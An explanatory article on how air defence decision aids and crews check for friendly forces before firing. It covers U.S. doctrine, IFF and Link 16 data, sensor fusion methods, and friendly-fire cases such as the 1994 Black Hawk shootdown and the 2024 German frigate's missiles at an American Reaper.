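# How AI systems check for friendly forces before air defence weapons fire

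## What has to be settled before an air defence unit fires

Air defence units try to find and destroy enemy aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach their targets. Friendly aircraft use the same airspace, and the units are often positioned among friendly troops. So before a unit fires, a person or system must establish that the target is not friendly and that no friendly forces are where the weapon will fly, burst or fall. This step is the friendly-force check. Missing a friend can lead to fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces (also called friendly fire), while wrongly stopping fire at a real attacker may let it get through.

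Software has done part of this work for decades. Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system that entered service in the 1980s, had an automatic identification mode from early on. Such a program is a decision aid, which gathers information and recommends an action, or takes the action itself if its operators have configured it to. People now call many such programs AI, though they work in very different ways.

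### One engagement, from radar return to shot

The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, divides an engagement into six steps: surveil; detect; track and identify; evaluate the threat and assign a weapon; engage; and assess. When the radar of a battery guarding an airfield first detects an object, the crew knows only that something is there. The computer links successive radar returns into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The crew or the software then works out what the object is (a cruise missile rather than a decoy, for example) and whose side it belongs to.

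The next step is threat evaluation, which means working out what the object is heading for, and where and when it would strike. This helps determine the choice of weapon, meaning a particular unit, launcher and missile, plus a sensor to guide the missile if it needs one. An authorised commander then gives the engagement order, which permits a unit to fire at a particular target. After the unit fires, the crew checks the result to see whether a second shot is necessary.

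The friendly-force check comes at two points along this path. The first is the identification step. The second is in the Army's separate list of engagement tasks, where "Clear the target area" comes after the choice of weapon and immediately before the order to engage. The list doesn't explain the phrase, which could also cover warning people where the attacker will come down. Whatever the Army meant, a late check for friendly forces makes sense, because a crew can't know which airspace must be empty until it knows which weapon will cross it, from which launcher, and where it will meet the target. The crew therefore needs to check again after identifying the track.

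### Two questions that come apart

Identification settles whether this track is a friend. Deconfliction, in the moments before a shot, settles whether any friend is in the space that the weapon, its debris or a missed interceptor will cross. (More broadly the word means keeping friendly forces and friendly weapons out of each other's way in space and time.)

Two hypothetical cases show the difference between identifying the target correctly and keeping other friendly aircraft safe. In the first, a crew correctly identifies a drone as hostile. The drone is 12 kilometres north of the battery at a height of 600 metres, and a friendly helicopter is flying home on the same bearing, 7 kilometres from the battery at 300 metres. A missile flying straight from the launcher to the drone would be at 350 metres when it reached the helicopter's position. It would pass about 50 metres above the helicopter,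 or hit it if the missile's seeker locked onto the nearer aircraft. In the second case, the target is a friendly jet whose radio equipment has failed, and no other aircraft is nearby. The crew correctly concludes that no bystander is at risk, but mistakes the jet for an enemy and kills a friendly pilot.

Under *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on air and missile threats, planners do much of the deconfliction in advance. They write procedures to reduce the danger outgoing missiles pose to aircraft. For ballistic missile defence, they allow for interceptors' flight paths and falling debris, which is a bigger concern over cities. They also divide the sky into zones. Surface-to-air missiles normally engage targets in a missile engagement zone, and fighters do so in a fighter engagement zone. Where these zones overlap on the map, planners can separate them by height. In a joint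 engagement zone, missiles and fighters operate in the same airspace. The Joint Chiefs consider this appropriate only where commanders have high confidence in their shared picture of the air and in the controls that keep missiles from hitting friendly fighters.

All of this protects friendly forces that are where the plan puts them. The unit also has to check for friendly forces when it is about to fire, because a helicopter may have strayed or a patrol may have moved since the morning.

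### Who may identify, and who may fire

American doctrine separates the authority to identify a target from the authority to fire at it. Identification authority is the power to label an unknown contact. Commit authority is the power to order a unit to prepare, for instance by telling a battery to track and target an object, but firing requires engagement authority. Even when one headquarters holds both commit and engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to engage as separate.

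These definitions come from the April 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, which a new edition replaced in April 2023. The same three authorities still seem to be in use. They appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), though that paper is advisory and does not have the force of doctrine.

The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, normally delegates authority to fire to an area air defence commander, who may pass it down to regional or sector commanders and sometimes further. How far down it goes depends on the threat. In the 2017 edition, the decision to fire at cruise missiles and drones goes to the lowest level of short-range units, and the decision on ballistic missiles goes to the missile batteries. The decision on enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher.

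Time partly explains why the authority to fire sits at different levels for different targets. The U.S. Army notes that units armed with Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles, and with guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds cannot wait for permission to travel down the chain of command. The risk of a mistake probably explains some of the rest, since a ballistic missile has a distinct flight profile, while friend and enemy may fly the same type of aircraft. Drones are an exception. The most junior people in the system decide whether to fire at them, even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that many small friendly drones carry no identification equipment and look similar or identical to hostile ones.

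A unit under "centralized control" must request permission to fire on each target. Under "decentralized control", it may fire while a higher headquarters watches and steps in only in exceptional cases. "Autonomous operations" refers to a unit that has lost all communication with its headquarters, rather than to a machine choosing targets. The unit's commander then carries the whole responsibility for firing.

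### Electronic evidence and agreed procedure

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define combat identification as characterising an object accurately enough to support a decision to engage, which does not require certainty. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of craft it is; and what its operators intend to do. A crew can know that a track is a transport aircraft without knowing whose it is.

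Doctrine gives crews two ways to identify an object. Positive identification uses evidence from the object itself, most of it electronic. A friendly transponder automatically answers a coded radio question, a system called IFF (identification friend or foe). Friendly units also broadcast their positions over Link 16, the encrypted network that Western forces share, and a radar signature can reveal the type of aircraft. A sighting through binoculars also counts. Procedural identification uses behaviour. Friendly aircraft keep to the routes, heights and times in a published airspace control order, so a crew presumes that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly. The crew may presume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks these rules and nobody has positively identified it.

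The U.S. Air Force calls electronic identification methods the fastest and most reliable, and uses visual and procedural ones when it must. Procedural methods can fail when a damaged friendly aircraft breaks the rules by taking the shortest path home, or when an enemy works out the safe corridor and flies along it. Commanders sometimes choose the weaker method knowingly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of many aircraft and cruise missiles attacking at once, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, when a commander may accept lower confidence and more risk to friendly aircraft so that no attacker gets through. Another procedure extends one aircraft's identity to others flying in support of it, which the doctrine describes as "guilt by association". This can misidentify a friendly aircraft that flies too near an enemy, or an enemy that flies close behind a friendly one.

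Many tracks are never firmly identified. Whether a unit may fire on them depends on the weapons control status, a standing instruction that the area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, sets for a given area and time.

| Status | What a unit may fire at | A track that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Targets it must fire on in self-defence, or on orders from higher authority | No shot without such an order |
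| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement | No shot |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly, within the rules of engagement | Shot permitted |

The right of self-defence applies under all three weapons control statuses. A friendly pilot with a dead transponder is safe under weapons tight unless somebody wrongly labels the aircraft hostile, but under weapons free the unit may fire at the aircraft until somebody establishes that it is friendly. A decision aid that checks for friendly forces therefore needs the current status as an input, because the same evidence should lead to a different recommendation under each status.

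### How much the machine does

Air defence systems can be automated to different degrees. At the lowest level, the system displays tracks and any evidence it has about them, and people identify the targets, choose the weapons and fire. At the next level, the system recommends which tracks to treat as hostile and which launcher to use, but a person still has to act before a weapon is fired. At a higher level, the system fires unless someone vetoes the shot in time, and at the highest level it fires on its own.

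An air defence system can automate identification and firing to different degrees. Patriot has separate settings for the two, with identification either automatic or manual and engagement either automatic or semi-automatic. A crew may therefore control the firing decision while relying on the computer to identify the target. A human still formally authorises the shot, but if the crew has no independent evidence, that authorisation depends entirely on the computer's identification.

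The Joint Chiefs of Staff list aircraft carriers, ships with the Aegis combat system and Patriot batteries as able to identify tracks automatically, with "no man in the loop". Automatic identification reduces work and gives a faster answer when the sky is crowded. The Joint Chiefs say it could also lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy.

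In Patriot and in THAAD, a longer-range system used against ballistic missiles, the order "engage hold" stops the system from automatically engaging one specified target. The U.S. Army describes its main use as preventing a redundant second engagement of a target already under fire. The usual order for protecting friendly forces is "hold fire", which also requires crews to stop missiles already in flight from reaching the target, if that is technically possible. A shoulder-fired Stinger guides itself after launch, so a "hold fire" order can do little once the crew has fired.

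The shortage of time pushes armed forces towards the higher degrees of automation. Suppose, in round figures, that a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second comes over the radar's horizon 30 kilometres away, and that the defenders want to hit it no closer than 10 kilometres. The missile covers the 20 kilometres between those points in 80 seconds. The interceptor needs about 10 seconds to reach it, and the radar needs perhaps another 10 to form a steady track. That leaves one minute to identify the target, evaluate the threat, choose a weapon, check for friendly forces along the flight path, and give the order. If eight missiles arrive together and one officer takes them in turn, each gets seven and a half seconds. The U.S. Army expects attacks of about this kind, with a mix of weapons arriving nearly at once from different directions and heights.

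Lack of time is a strong argument for automatic fire against missiles and rockets. It is a much weaker one for aircraft, which usually leave more time and are far more likely to be friendly. Limiting automatic fire to missiles and rockets, and leaving decisions about aircraft to people, works only if the machine first tells the two apart correctly. If it mistakes a friendly jet for an incoming missile, as a Patriot battery did in 2003, the decision to fire on the jet is made with the least time and the least human attention.

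### Three kinds of software under one name

Fixed rules are the oldest kind. Engineers or officers write down conditions, and the computer applies them to every track the same way. The identification matrix in *JP 3-01*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a logic tree for sorting tracks into friendly, hostile, unknown or neutral, has this form whether a person or a computer works through it. A simple version might label a track friendly if it gives a valid IFF reply. Without a valid reply, it might presume the track friendly if it is inside a safe corridor at the right height, label it hostile if it is outside every corridor and diving at a defended site, and otherwise leave it unknown. After a mistake, an investigator can read the rules and find the one that produced it. The rules go wrong in cases their writers did not foresee, or when a friend matches the description of an enemy.

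A trained classifier is built from labelled examples rather than a list of written rules. Developers give a program thousands of these examples, perhaps radar returns from known aircraft and drones, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. For a new track, the classifier returns a score, such as 0.93 for "hostile drone", and somebody has to decide how high the score must be for the label to be accepted. Classifiers can pick up patterns too subtle for anyone to write down, but they can also return a confident score for an object unlike anything in the training examples, and nobody can trace that score to a single line of code.

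Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. This training does not suit them to reading raw radar returns. They could instead find the right paragraph of an airspace control order, request positions from several databases, or explain to an officer why a track looks hostile. Their typical error is a fluent but false statement, for example that a corridor closed at noon when the order gives two o'clock.

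The older automatic functions in Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so neither their mistaken identifications nor a good record would be evidence of how a language model would behave. A single decision aid can also combine different kinds of system. For example, a classifier might label the track, a language model might collect the positions of nearby friendly units, and a few lines of fixed rules might compare those positions with the interceptor's path and block the shot if any unit is too close.

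## What information the check requests, and how each source fails

No single source covers every friendly aircraft, soldier and ship near a planned shot. A decision aid, or an officer doing the same job by radio, has to question several sources and combine the answers. For the drone in the earlier example, 12 kilometres north of the battery at a height of 600 metres, the request might read like this in plain words:

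> List every friendly aircraft, ground unit and ship within 2 kilometres of the straight line from our launcher to the drone, and within 3 kilometres of the drone itself, from the ground up to 1,500 metres, between 14:32:00 and 14:33:30. Use aircraft positions no more than 10 seconds old and ground positions no more than 5 minutes old. List older reports separately, and name every source that did not respond.

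The numbers in this request are illustrative. A helicopter flying at 70 metres a second covers 700 metres in 10 seconds and 4.2 kilometres in a minute, so a minute-old position is a poor guide to whether it is inside a 2-kilometre corridor. A jet at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres in 10 seconds, so this request is too narrow for jets. The height band starts at the ground because debris and missed interceptors fall. The time window has to last until the missile has hit something or destroyed itself, and the search has to include aircraft that could fly into the corridor before then.

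### IFF replies

IFF is the quickest way to query the target itself. The unit sends the coded question with an interrogator. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the four kinds of signal, called modes, that American F-15 fighters could use in 1994. Mode 1 was a general signal with only 32 possible codes. Mode 2 had 4,096 codes and identified an individual aircraft. Mode 3 was an unencrypted signal that civilian aircraft also used. Mode 4 was encrypted and gave high confidence that an aircraft was friendly, but it worked only if both aircraft had compatible codes loaded. Its successor, Mode 5, has stronger encryption, and some Mode 5 transponders can also report the aircraft's position.

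A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need the secret code or captured equipment to produce one. A missing reply is much harder to interpret. The aircraft may be hostile, a civilian aircraft with no military transponder, or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. The interrogator may also be faulty, or a hill may block the signal. IFF problems of this kind contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

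*Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, concluded that question-and-answer systems sort targets into friends and unknowns. Other methods have to find the enemies among the unknowns. The study noted that most shooters would hesitate to fire merely because a target had not replied. That hesitation is reasonable when most aircraft in the area are friendly, because a silent one may well be a friend with faulty equipment.

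### Self-reported positions over Link 16

Units on Link 16 broadcast their identity, position, height, course and speed in PPLI (precise participant location and identification) messages. A decision aid reads the latest broadcasts and looks for any unit inside the corridor, so it doesn't have to query each one. The broadcasts can reveal a friend that the battery's own radar can't see, such as a helicopter behind a ridge.

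The aid must also determine whether a broadcast and a radar track come from the same aircraft. If a friendly aircraft's reported position is off by two kilometres, the display may show a friend in one place and an unknown object in another. The crew could then fire at the "unknown", believing the friend is elsewhere.

If no Link 16 broadcast comes from the corridor, a friendly unit may still be there. Many helicopters, small drones and allied units have no Link 16 terminal, and others have the wrong encryption key or are out of radio range. In all these cases, the display looks the same as it does when no friend is there. In 2024, a US cruiser shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after problems with both IFF and Link 16.

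### The airspace control order and the flight schedule

Along with the airspace control order, commanders publish a schedule of the day's flights with their times and IFF codes. American forces call this schedule the air tasking order. The AI system checks whether either document places a friendly flight in the corridor during the time window, and whether the target's movements match a planned flight.

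Both documents describe plans, so they become wrong when a flight leaves late or changes its route. Some flights never get a precise entry. GAO found that planners in northern Iraq listed army helicopters "as required" instead of giving flight times, because the helicopters' schedules were so uncertain. A computer searching that list for flights between 14:32 and 14:34 would find nothing, even if a helicopter was in the air.

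A schedule can also help an attacker. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited preliminary reports that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. If those reports were right, this was a false hold, in which the check stops fire at a real attacker.

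### Tracks from other radars and aircraft

The check requests what neighbouring units have detected at the target's position, the identity they have given the target, and their evidence for it, because another unit may have a better view. An airborne radar can see low-flying aircraft that hills hide from a battery, and a second interrogator may receive an IFF reply that the first one missed.

The evidence behind a label matters because networks let units copy one another's labels. Suppose one battery labels a track hostile after its interrogator fails, and two others accept the label. A fourth crew would see three units in agreement, but only one of them examined the aircraft. If a neighbour reports no track, the crew also needs to know whether the neighbour's radar covers that part of the sky.

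### Troops and ships under the flight path

For friendly ground forces, the check relies on databases of reported positions. The defence company BAE Systems built one of the best-documented query systems, the Combat Identification Server. Defense One's *Strike aircraft might get new combat ID tool* (2011) explains that after a pilot chooses a target, the server searches several sources, including Blue Force Tracking, a US network that reports the locations of friendly forces. The server then returns the five friendly positions closest to the target. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems demos combat identification system at Eglin AFB* reports a response time of under 10 seconds. BAE Systems (2012) announced that US forces had deployed the server to Afghanistan.

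The server automated the query, but it served pilots attacking ground targets. An air defence unit would need a different search, because the five friendly positions nearest the target could all be beyond it while a patrol closer to the launcher stood under the missile's path. A limit of five would also leave out a sixth unit. The server's answers also depend on old reports. *Combat Identification Server Correlation Report*, a patent document on the technology, describes them as the "latest known" friendly positions. A patrol that walks at 1.5 metres a second can be 450 metres from its latest known position after five minutes.

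NATO's format for sharing friendly positions partly addresses the problem of outdated reports. According to Knogin, a company that sells software for reading the format, each report includes an identity, position, height, speed, heading and timestamp. A program can use the timestamp to reject an old report, and the speed and heading to estimate where the unit is now. The reports don't cover soldiers who carry no transmitter or allies who don't share their positions.

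Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position over a civilian radio system called AIS. Warships can switch theirs off, so a friendly ship may be present where an AIS display shows none.

### Other units' engagements and the state of the equipment

Another battery may already be firing at the drone, or a friendly fighter may be chasing it. The check therefore requests data on who is engaging which target, with what weapon, and until when. A fighter 10 kilometres behind the drone may be outside the corridor now but inside it when the missile arrives. A unit that has lost its communications can still fire but can't tell its neighbours, so an absence of reported engagements is reassuring only if the other units can report.

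Faulty equipment could explain silence from any of these sources, so the check should also request the equipment's status, including when the interrogator last received a valid reply from a known friend, when each data link last delivered a message, and whether the encryption codes are current. Interrogating an aircraft that the crew already knows to be friendly is a better test than looking for a green "on" light, which shows only that a device has power.

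Databases also need testing. *Combat Identification Server Correlation Report* proposes software that would watch target messages on Link 16 and record how a server responds to each one. Its inventors claimed that no other server of this type could assess its own performance, though they had an interest in saying so. Without such a record, nobody would know how often a server had missed friendly troops.

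### An answer with its gaps

An answer to the sample request might look like this:

| Source | Answer at 14:32:05 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal to the drone | No reply to three Mode 5 attempts | Whether the drone has a transponder |
| Link 16 self-reported positions | One friendly jet, 20 km to the east; none in the corridor | Friends without a working terminal |
| Airspace control order and schedule | No route through the corridor; one medical helicopter listed "as required" | Whether the helicopter is flying, and where |
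| Neighbouring battery's radar | No answer; last update 95 seconds ago | Anything that has appeared since |
| Ground-position database | One patrol 6 km to the north, in a report 22 minutes old | Where the patrol is now |
| Ship positions | None, since the corridor is over land | Nothing relevant |
| Other units' engagements | None reported | Whether the neighbouring battery is firing |
| Equipment state | Last valid IFF reply from a known friend 40 minutes ago | Whether the interrogator still works |

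A hurried officer or a badly designed program could summarise this table as "no friendly aircraft in the corridor". In the earlier example, though, a friendly helicopter was flying home 7 kilometres north of the battery, directly below the missile's path. It could be the medical helicopter in the schedule. The summary would then be a false clear, a check that reports no friendly force when one is there, even though every entry in the table is accurate.

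Finding no reports of friendly forces is evidence that none are present only to the extent that the sources would have reported them. A friendly helicopter appears in the results only if its equipment works, its report reaches the database in time, and the search covers the right place. The Link 16 result provides almost no evidence about whether a helicopter without a Link 16 terminal is present.

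A database that searches its records and finds no friendly forces may return an empty list, and so may a failed connection. If the program records both as "none", it treats a failed connection as evidence that no friendly forces are present. A language model that receives only the empty list could then write confidently that the airspace is clear. The program needs separate values for "searched, none found", "did not answer" and "does not cover this kind of unit", and it has to keep them separate through to the final recommendation.

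### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots used electronic interrogators, but no automated decision aid recommended the attack. They misidentified the helicopters by eye.

The helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone. An AWACS, an aircraft with a large radar and a team of controllers, was watching the zone from over Turkey. GAO found that the AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks were there, but the F-15 pilots did not. The fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, and the schedule gave no times for the helicopters. The pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to the AWACS, and nobody told them about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews couldn't hear these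 conversations because their radios were on a different frequency.

The AWACS was also receiving the IFF replies that the fighters reported missing. Intermittent friendly replies began about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent over the next three minutes, and then continued without interruption for two. During the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters appeared too close together on the AWACS screens for the crew to tell them apart. A program comparing those replies with the pilots' reported contacts would have had grounds to recommend "hold". To keep recommending it after the symbols merged, the program would have needed to retain the helicopters' identity.

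The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed a wrong code for the missing Mode 1 reply. The Black Hawks were using the Mode 1 code for flights outside the zone, and the fighters were set to the code for inside it. GAO rejected this explanation and agreed with a later Air Force analysis, which found that some of the interrogations the lead pilot described should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The helicopters were sending the correct Mode 2 codes.

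The missing Mode 4 replies remain unexplained. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first attempt had produced a positive Mode 4 reply. Nine days later he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Tests found that the lead fighter's interrogator could display Mode 4 replies. The wingman's could not display the Mode 4 signals from a test set, though later laboratory work found no problem that would have affected its performance. The crash destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other had been on, but the laboratory couldn't establish whether it was fully working. If investigators couldn't explain the missing replies after laboratory tests, a crew with a minute to decide is very unlikely to. The brief positive reply should have counted for more than the missing ones, because an enemy helicopter would have had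 great difficulty producing it.

The lead pilot then looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, and the wingman looked for two or three. They mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed helicopter, and fired. The airspace control order required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft directly to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, but they did not. The officer knew about the intercept anyway, but he did not expect the pilots to fire so soon. GAO considered it difficult to predict whether a direct call would have changed the outcome.

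Commanders addressed several of these gaps. They put helicopter flight times in the schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had crews paint white stripes on the rotor blades. Before any aircraft entered the zone, they also required spoken confirmation that its Mode 4 check worked.

The failure to pass on information was not unusual. The Office of Technology Assessment published a US Army analysis of 58 friendly-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. The analysis attributed 45 per cent of them to poor coordination and 26 per cent to misidentified targets. Those incidents involved direct fire, which is mostly a problem in ground combat, so the percentages may not hold for air defence.

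### Friendly drones

Drones make the check harder because many carry no IFF transponder. A transponder adds weight, cost and power use to an aircraft its owners may expect to lose, and an enemy may capture the transponder. Small certified transponders are also fairly new. *Certified Identify Friend or Foe Capability Expands the Use of Drones*, a sponsored article from the manufacturer Sagetech Avionics, dates the first one for military drones to February 2021.

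Even a large drone with a transponder may fly with it off. In late February 2024 (accounts give dates from the 25th to the 27th), the German frigate *Hessen*, protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea for the European Union, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, but both missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Navy Times, 2024) quotes a US official confirming that the drone was the target.

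The ship's crew did check for friendly forces. According to DW, the German broadcaster, they received no IFF signal and asked allies whether the drone was theirs. They then treated a negative answer, or no answer, as grounds for declaring it hostile. Bruxelles2 (2024), a defence news site, reports that allied operations centres had no information about the flight. It adds that 15 merchant ships were in the area, so people could also have died if the crew had held fire against a real attacker. The frigate's commander gave the order to fire.

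The head of the German navy called the engagement "textbook", which points to a weakness in the procedure. The crew appeared to have several pieces of evidence against the drone: no IFF reply, no known flight and no ally claiming it. But these may all have had the same cause. UAS Vision, citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that the Reaper belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation. If that operation did not share its flights with allies outside it, asking more of those allies would have added no information about the drone.

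In Ukraine the problem involves far more aircraft, most of them much smaller. dev.ua's *Aerorazvodka and Cossack Labs presented UA DroneID* (2025) reports that units used to coordinate many drone flights in online chats. Their own side's jamming, air defences or interceptors accounted for up to half of downed drones. Developers began work on UA DroneID, a Ukrainian identification system, in 2023. It sends a drone's identity and flight data to military computer systems, including the battlefield information system DELTA, so that other units can see the drone is friendly. By 2025 more than 15 manufacturers had adopted it.

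The system cut friendly-fire incidents by about 90 per cent, according to Aerorozvidka, the Ukrainian organisation that helped develop it. A large improvement is plausible, since shared positions are much easier to check than chat messages. But the figure comes from a developer, without the number of flights or losses before and after. It also can't apply to drones without the system, which still appear unidentified, as enemy drones do.

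Ukrainian crews can also mistake Russian drones for their own. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist cited in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, says interceptor pilots often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar drone. They fear it may belong to Ukraine's intelligence services, whose drones can cost $300,000, when it may be a Russian drone on its way home.

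Russian units have similar trouble, according to *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, an April 2026 article in the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Citing *The Moscow Times*, the article says mobile fire groups often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones and shoot them down, and some soldiers pass the wreckage off as Ukrainian to collect a reward. The outlet has an interest in embarrassing Russian forces, but if the account is accurate, Russian loss records understate friendly fire.

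Russia is also working on transponders for drones. DefenseMirror's *Rostec Begins Testing ‘Friend or Foe’ System for Drones* (2025) describes a 90-gram device from Rostec, a state-owned company, with a stated range of up to 100 kilometres. The device is light enough for many drones, but transmitting can reveal a drone to the enemy. Yaroslav Honchar, the head of Aerorozvidka, told Militarnyi that an identification system can affect a drone's visibility, though he considered coordination with other aircraft its main purpose. UA DroneID's developers plan to physically protect their modules in case of capture, because an enemy who got one working could make an attacking drone look friendly.

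## How the answers become "clear" or "hold"

For the drone 12 kilometres north of the battery, eight sources returned answers of different kinds and ages. A decision aid has to reduce them to the probability that the drone is friendly and the probability that the shot would hit other friendly forces. It outputs "clear" if both are low enough and "hold" if either is too high. If the evidence is too thin to support either answer, it should output "unknown".

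### Matching reports to tracks

A radar track gives a position without an identity, while a friendly unit's report gives both, but its position is already slightly out of date. To pair them, the aid moves each reported position forward along the reported course and looks for a nearby radar track with a similar height and speed. A jet that broadcast its position four seconds ago, flying east at 250 metres a second, should now be a kilometre further east. If exactly one track is within, say, 500 metres of that point, the aid attaches the jet's identity to it. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, Bodenmüller's 2018 paper from the aerospace company Airbus, describes this step in NATO's standard identification method, in which a report that fits no existing track starts a new one.

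The 500-metre limit is invented, and any limit involves a trade-off. A tight limit can leave the jet's own track unidentified, while a loose one can cause the system to mistake an attacker flying close behind for the jet.

Aircraft are harder to identify when their tracks cross. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, describes aircraft that fly too close together for the sensors to separate, so the system must work out afterwards which track belongs to which aircraft. If it matches them wrongly, friend and enemy swap labels, and every later calculation uses the wrong labels. A safer program keeps both possible pairings until new evidence, such as an IFF reply, shows which is correct.

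### How far an old report reaches

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second may be 7.5 kilometres from the position it reported 30 seconds ago. The aid therefore has to treat each friendly position as a circle whose radius is the friend's top speed multiplied by the age of the report, plus any error in the report itself. The friend also keeps moving while the missile flies, so a 10-second missile flight would increase the radius of the aircraft's circle to 10 kilometres. The aid could use the aircraft's last known course to narrow the circle, but only by assuming that the pilot has not turned.

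The aid then tests whether the circle touches the missile's corridor. In the earlier example, a friendly jet was 20 kilometres to the east. If its last broadcast was 10 seconds old, the jet could cover 5 kilometres before the missile had passed, so it would still be well outside the corridor. If the broadcast was 70 seconds old, the jet could be in the corridor. The patrol 6 kilometres to the north moves much more slowly, but its report was 22 minutes old, so it could be anywhere within about 2 kilometres of its reported position, and the missile's path crosses that circle.

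The circles grow quickly as reports age. A jet's circle covers about 20 square kilometres after 10 seconds and about 177 after 30. Near a busy airfield, a few dozen old reports could put a circle over every possible shot, and the aid would return "hold" for every target. Deleting the old reports would clear the display, but the aircraft could still be in the area.

### Ordered rules

The aid must also combine the evidence about the target's identity. If it uses fixed rules, the result can depend on their order. Suppose one rule labels anything in a safe corridor friendly, and another labels anything diving at the base hostile. If the corridor rule comes first, the aid would label a missile friendly if it followed the corridor before diving, but if the diving rule comes first, it would label a friendly jet hostile for descending steeply to land.

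*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, gives an example of a rule stated in words. A unit may engage if either a visual sighting or the radar signature indicates an enemy, provided that neither IFF nor the command network indicates a friend. With the paper's made-up figures for how often each of these four sources gives each answer, the rule would label 56 per cent of enemies and 1.7 per cent of friends hostile. Even the best possible combination of the same sources would mislabel about 1.6 per cent of friends to catch as many enemies.

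The rule's wording stays the same wherever the unit goes, and it doesn't account for the ratio of friends to enemies or for how bad each kind of mistake would be. With nine friends for each enemy, the rule would label about 28 friends hostile for every 100 enemies. With 4,000 friends for each enemy, it would label 125 friends hostile for every enemy.

### Bayesian updating

A program that uses Bayesian updating starts with the expected ratio of friends to enemies, then adjusts it for each piece of evidence according to how much more likely that evidence is from an enemy than from a friend. In Ralston's figures, 40 per cent of friends and 90 per cent of enemies fail to answer IFF. Silence is therefore 2.25 times as likely from an enemy, so the program divides the ratio by 2.25. A visual identification as an enemy is five times as likely if the aircraft is one, so the program then divides the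 result by five.

In the NATO method, as Bodenmüller describes it, every source has a table of such probabilities. The table for ships' AIS broadcasts includes an entry for "not received", which sets how much weight a missing broadcast gets. The program multiplies the entries together and factors in the expected mix of friendly, enemy and neutral craft in the area. It alerts the operator if two sources strongly disagree, or if the combined evidence points to something that should be very rare there. Units can also send each other these probabilities instead of finished labels.

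Bodenmüller published no error rates because the results are restricted. He wrote that the systems met military operators' expectations, but this is a manufacturer's judgement and gives little information about how often the systems mistake friends for enemies.

The arithmetic is easy compared with finding the numbers to put into it. Ralston considered measuring each sensor's performance the most critical step and probably the hardest, because performance changes with distance, height and viewing angle. As a stopgap, he suggested asking a panel of experts for estimates, but the output would then look just as precise as one based on thousands of trials.

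### Evidential reasoning

Suppose a sensor shows that an aircraft is one of two types, but not which one. Peri explains that a Bayesian program would normally divide the weight of that evidence equally between the two types. Evidential reasoning, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, assigns the weight to the pair as a whole, so the program can distinguish "it could be either" from "each is equally likely".

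The theory gives two numbers for each possibility. Belief is the weight of evidence pointing specifically to it, and plausibility adds the weight of evidence that doesn't rule it out. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) works through a case in which "friend" has a belief of 0.16 and a plausibility of 0.73. A low plausibility would mean that a friend was unlikely, but a low belief with a high plausibility means that the sensors have left the question largely open. To reach a decision, the program has to divide the undecided weight among the possibilities, which in this case makes the probability of a friend about 0.40. An officer who sees only the 0.40 can't tell whether the evidence is strong but conflicting or almost absent.

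Contradictory evidence causes difficulties of its own. Take two sources with invented figures. One puts 0.8 of its weight on "hostile" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the other puts 0.75 on "friend" and leaves 0.25 undecided. When the program multiplies these together, 0.6 of the total falls on the impossible result that the aircraft is both. Two rules deal with that contradiction differently:

| Rule | What happens to the contradiction | Hostile | Friend | Undecided |
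|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | Removed, and the rest scaled up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Yager's | Moved to "undecided" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Dempster's rule makes "hostile" look like a reasonable guess, while Yager's mainly shows that the sources disagree and that somebody should find out why. Yager's result is more useful for a friendly-force check if there is time to act on it.

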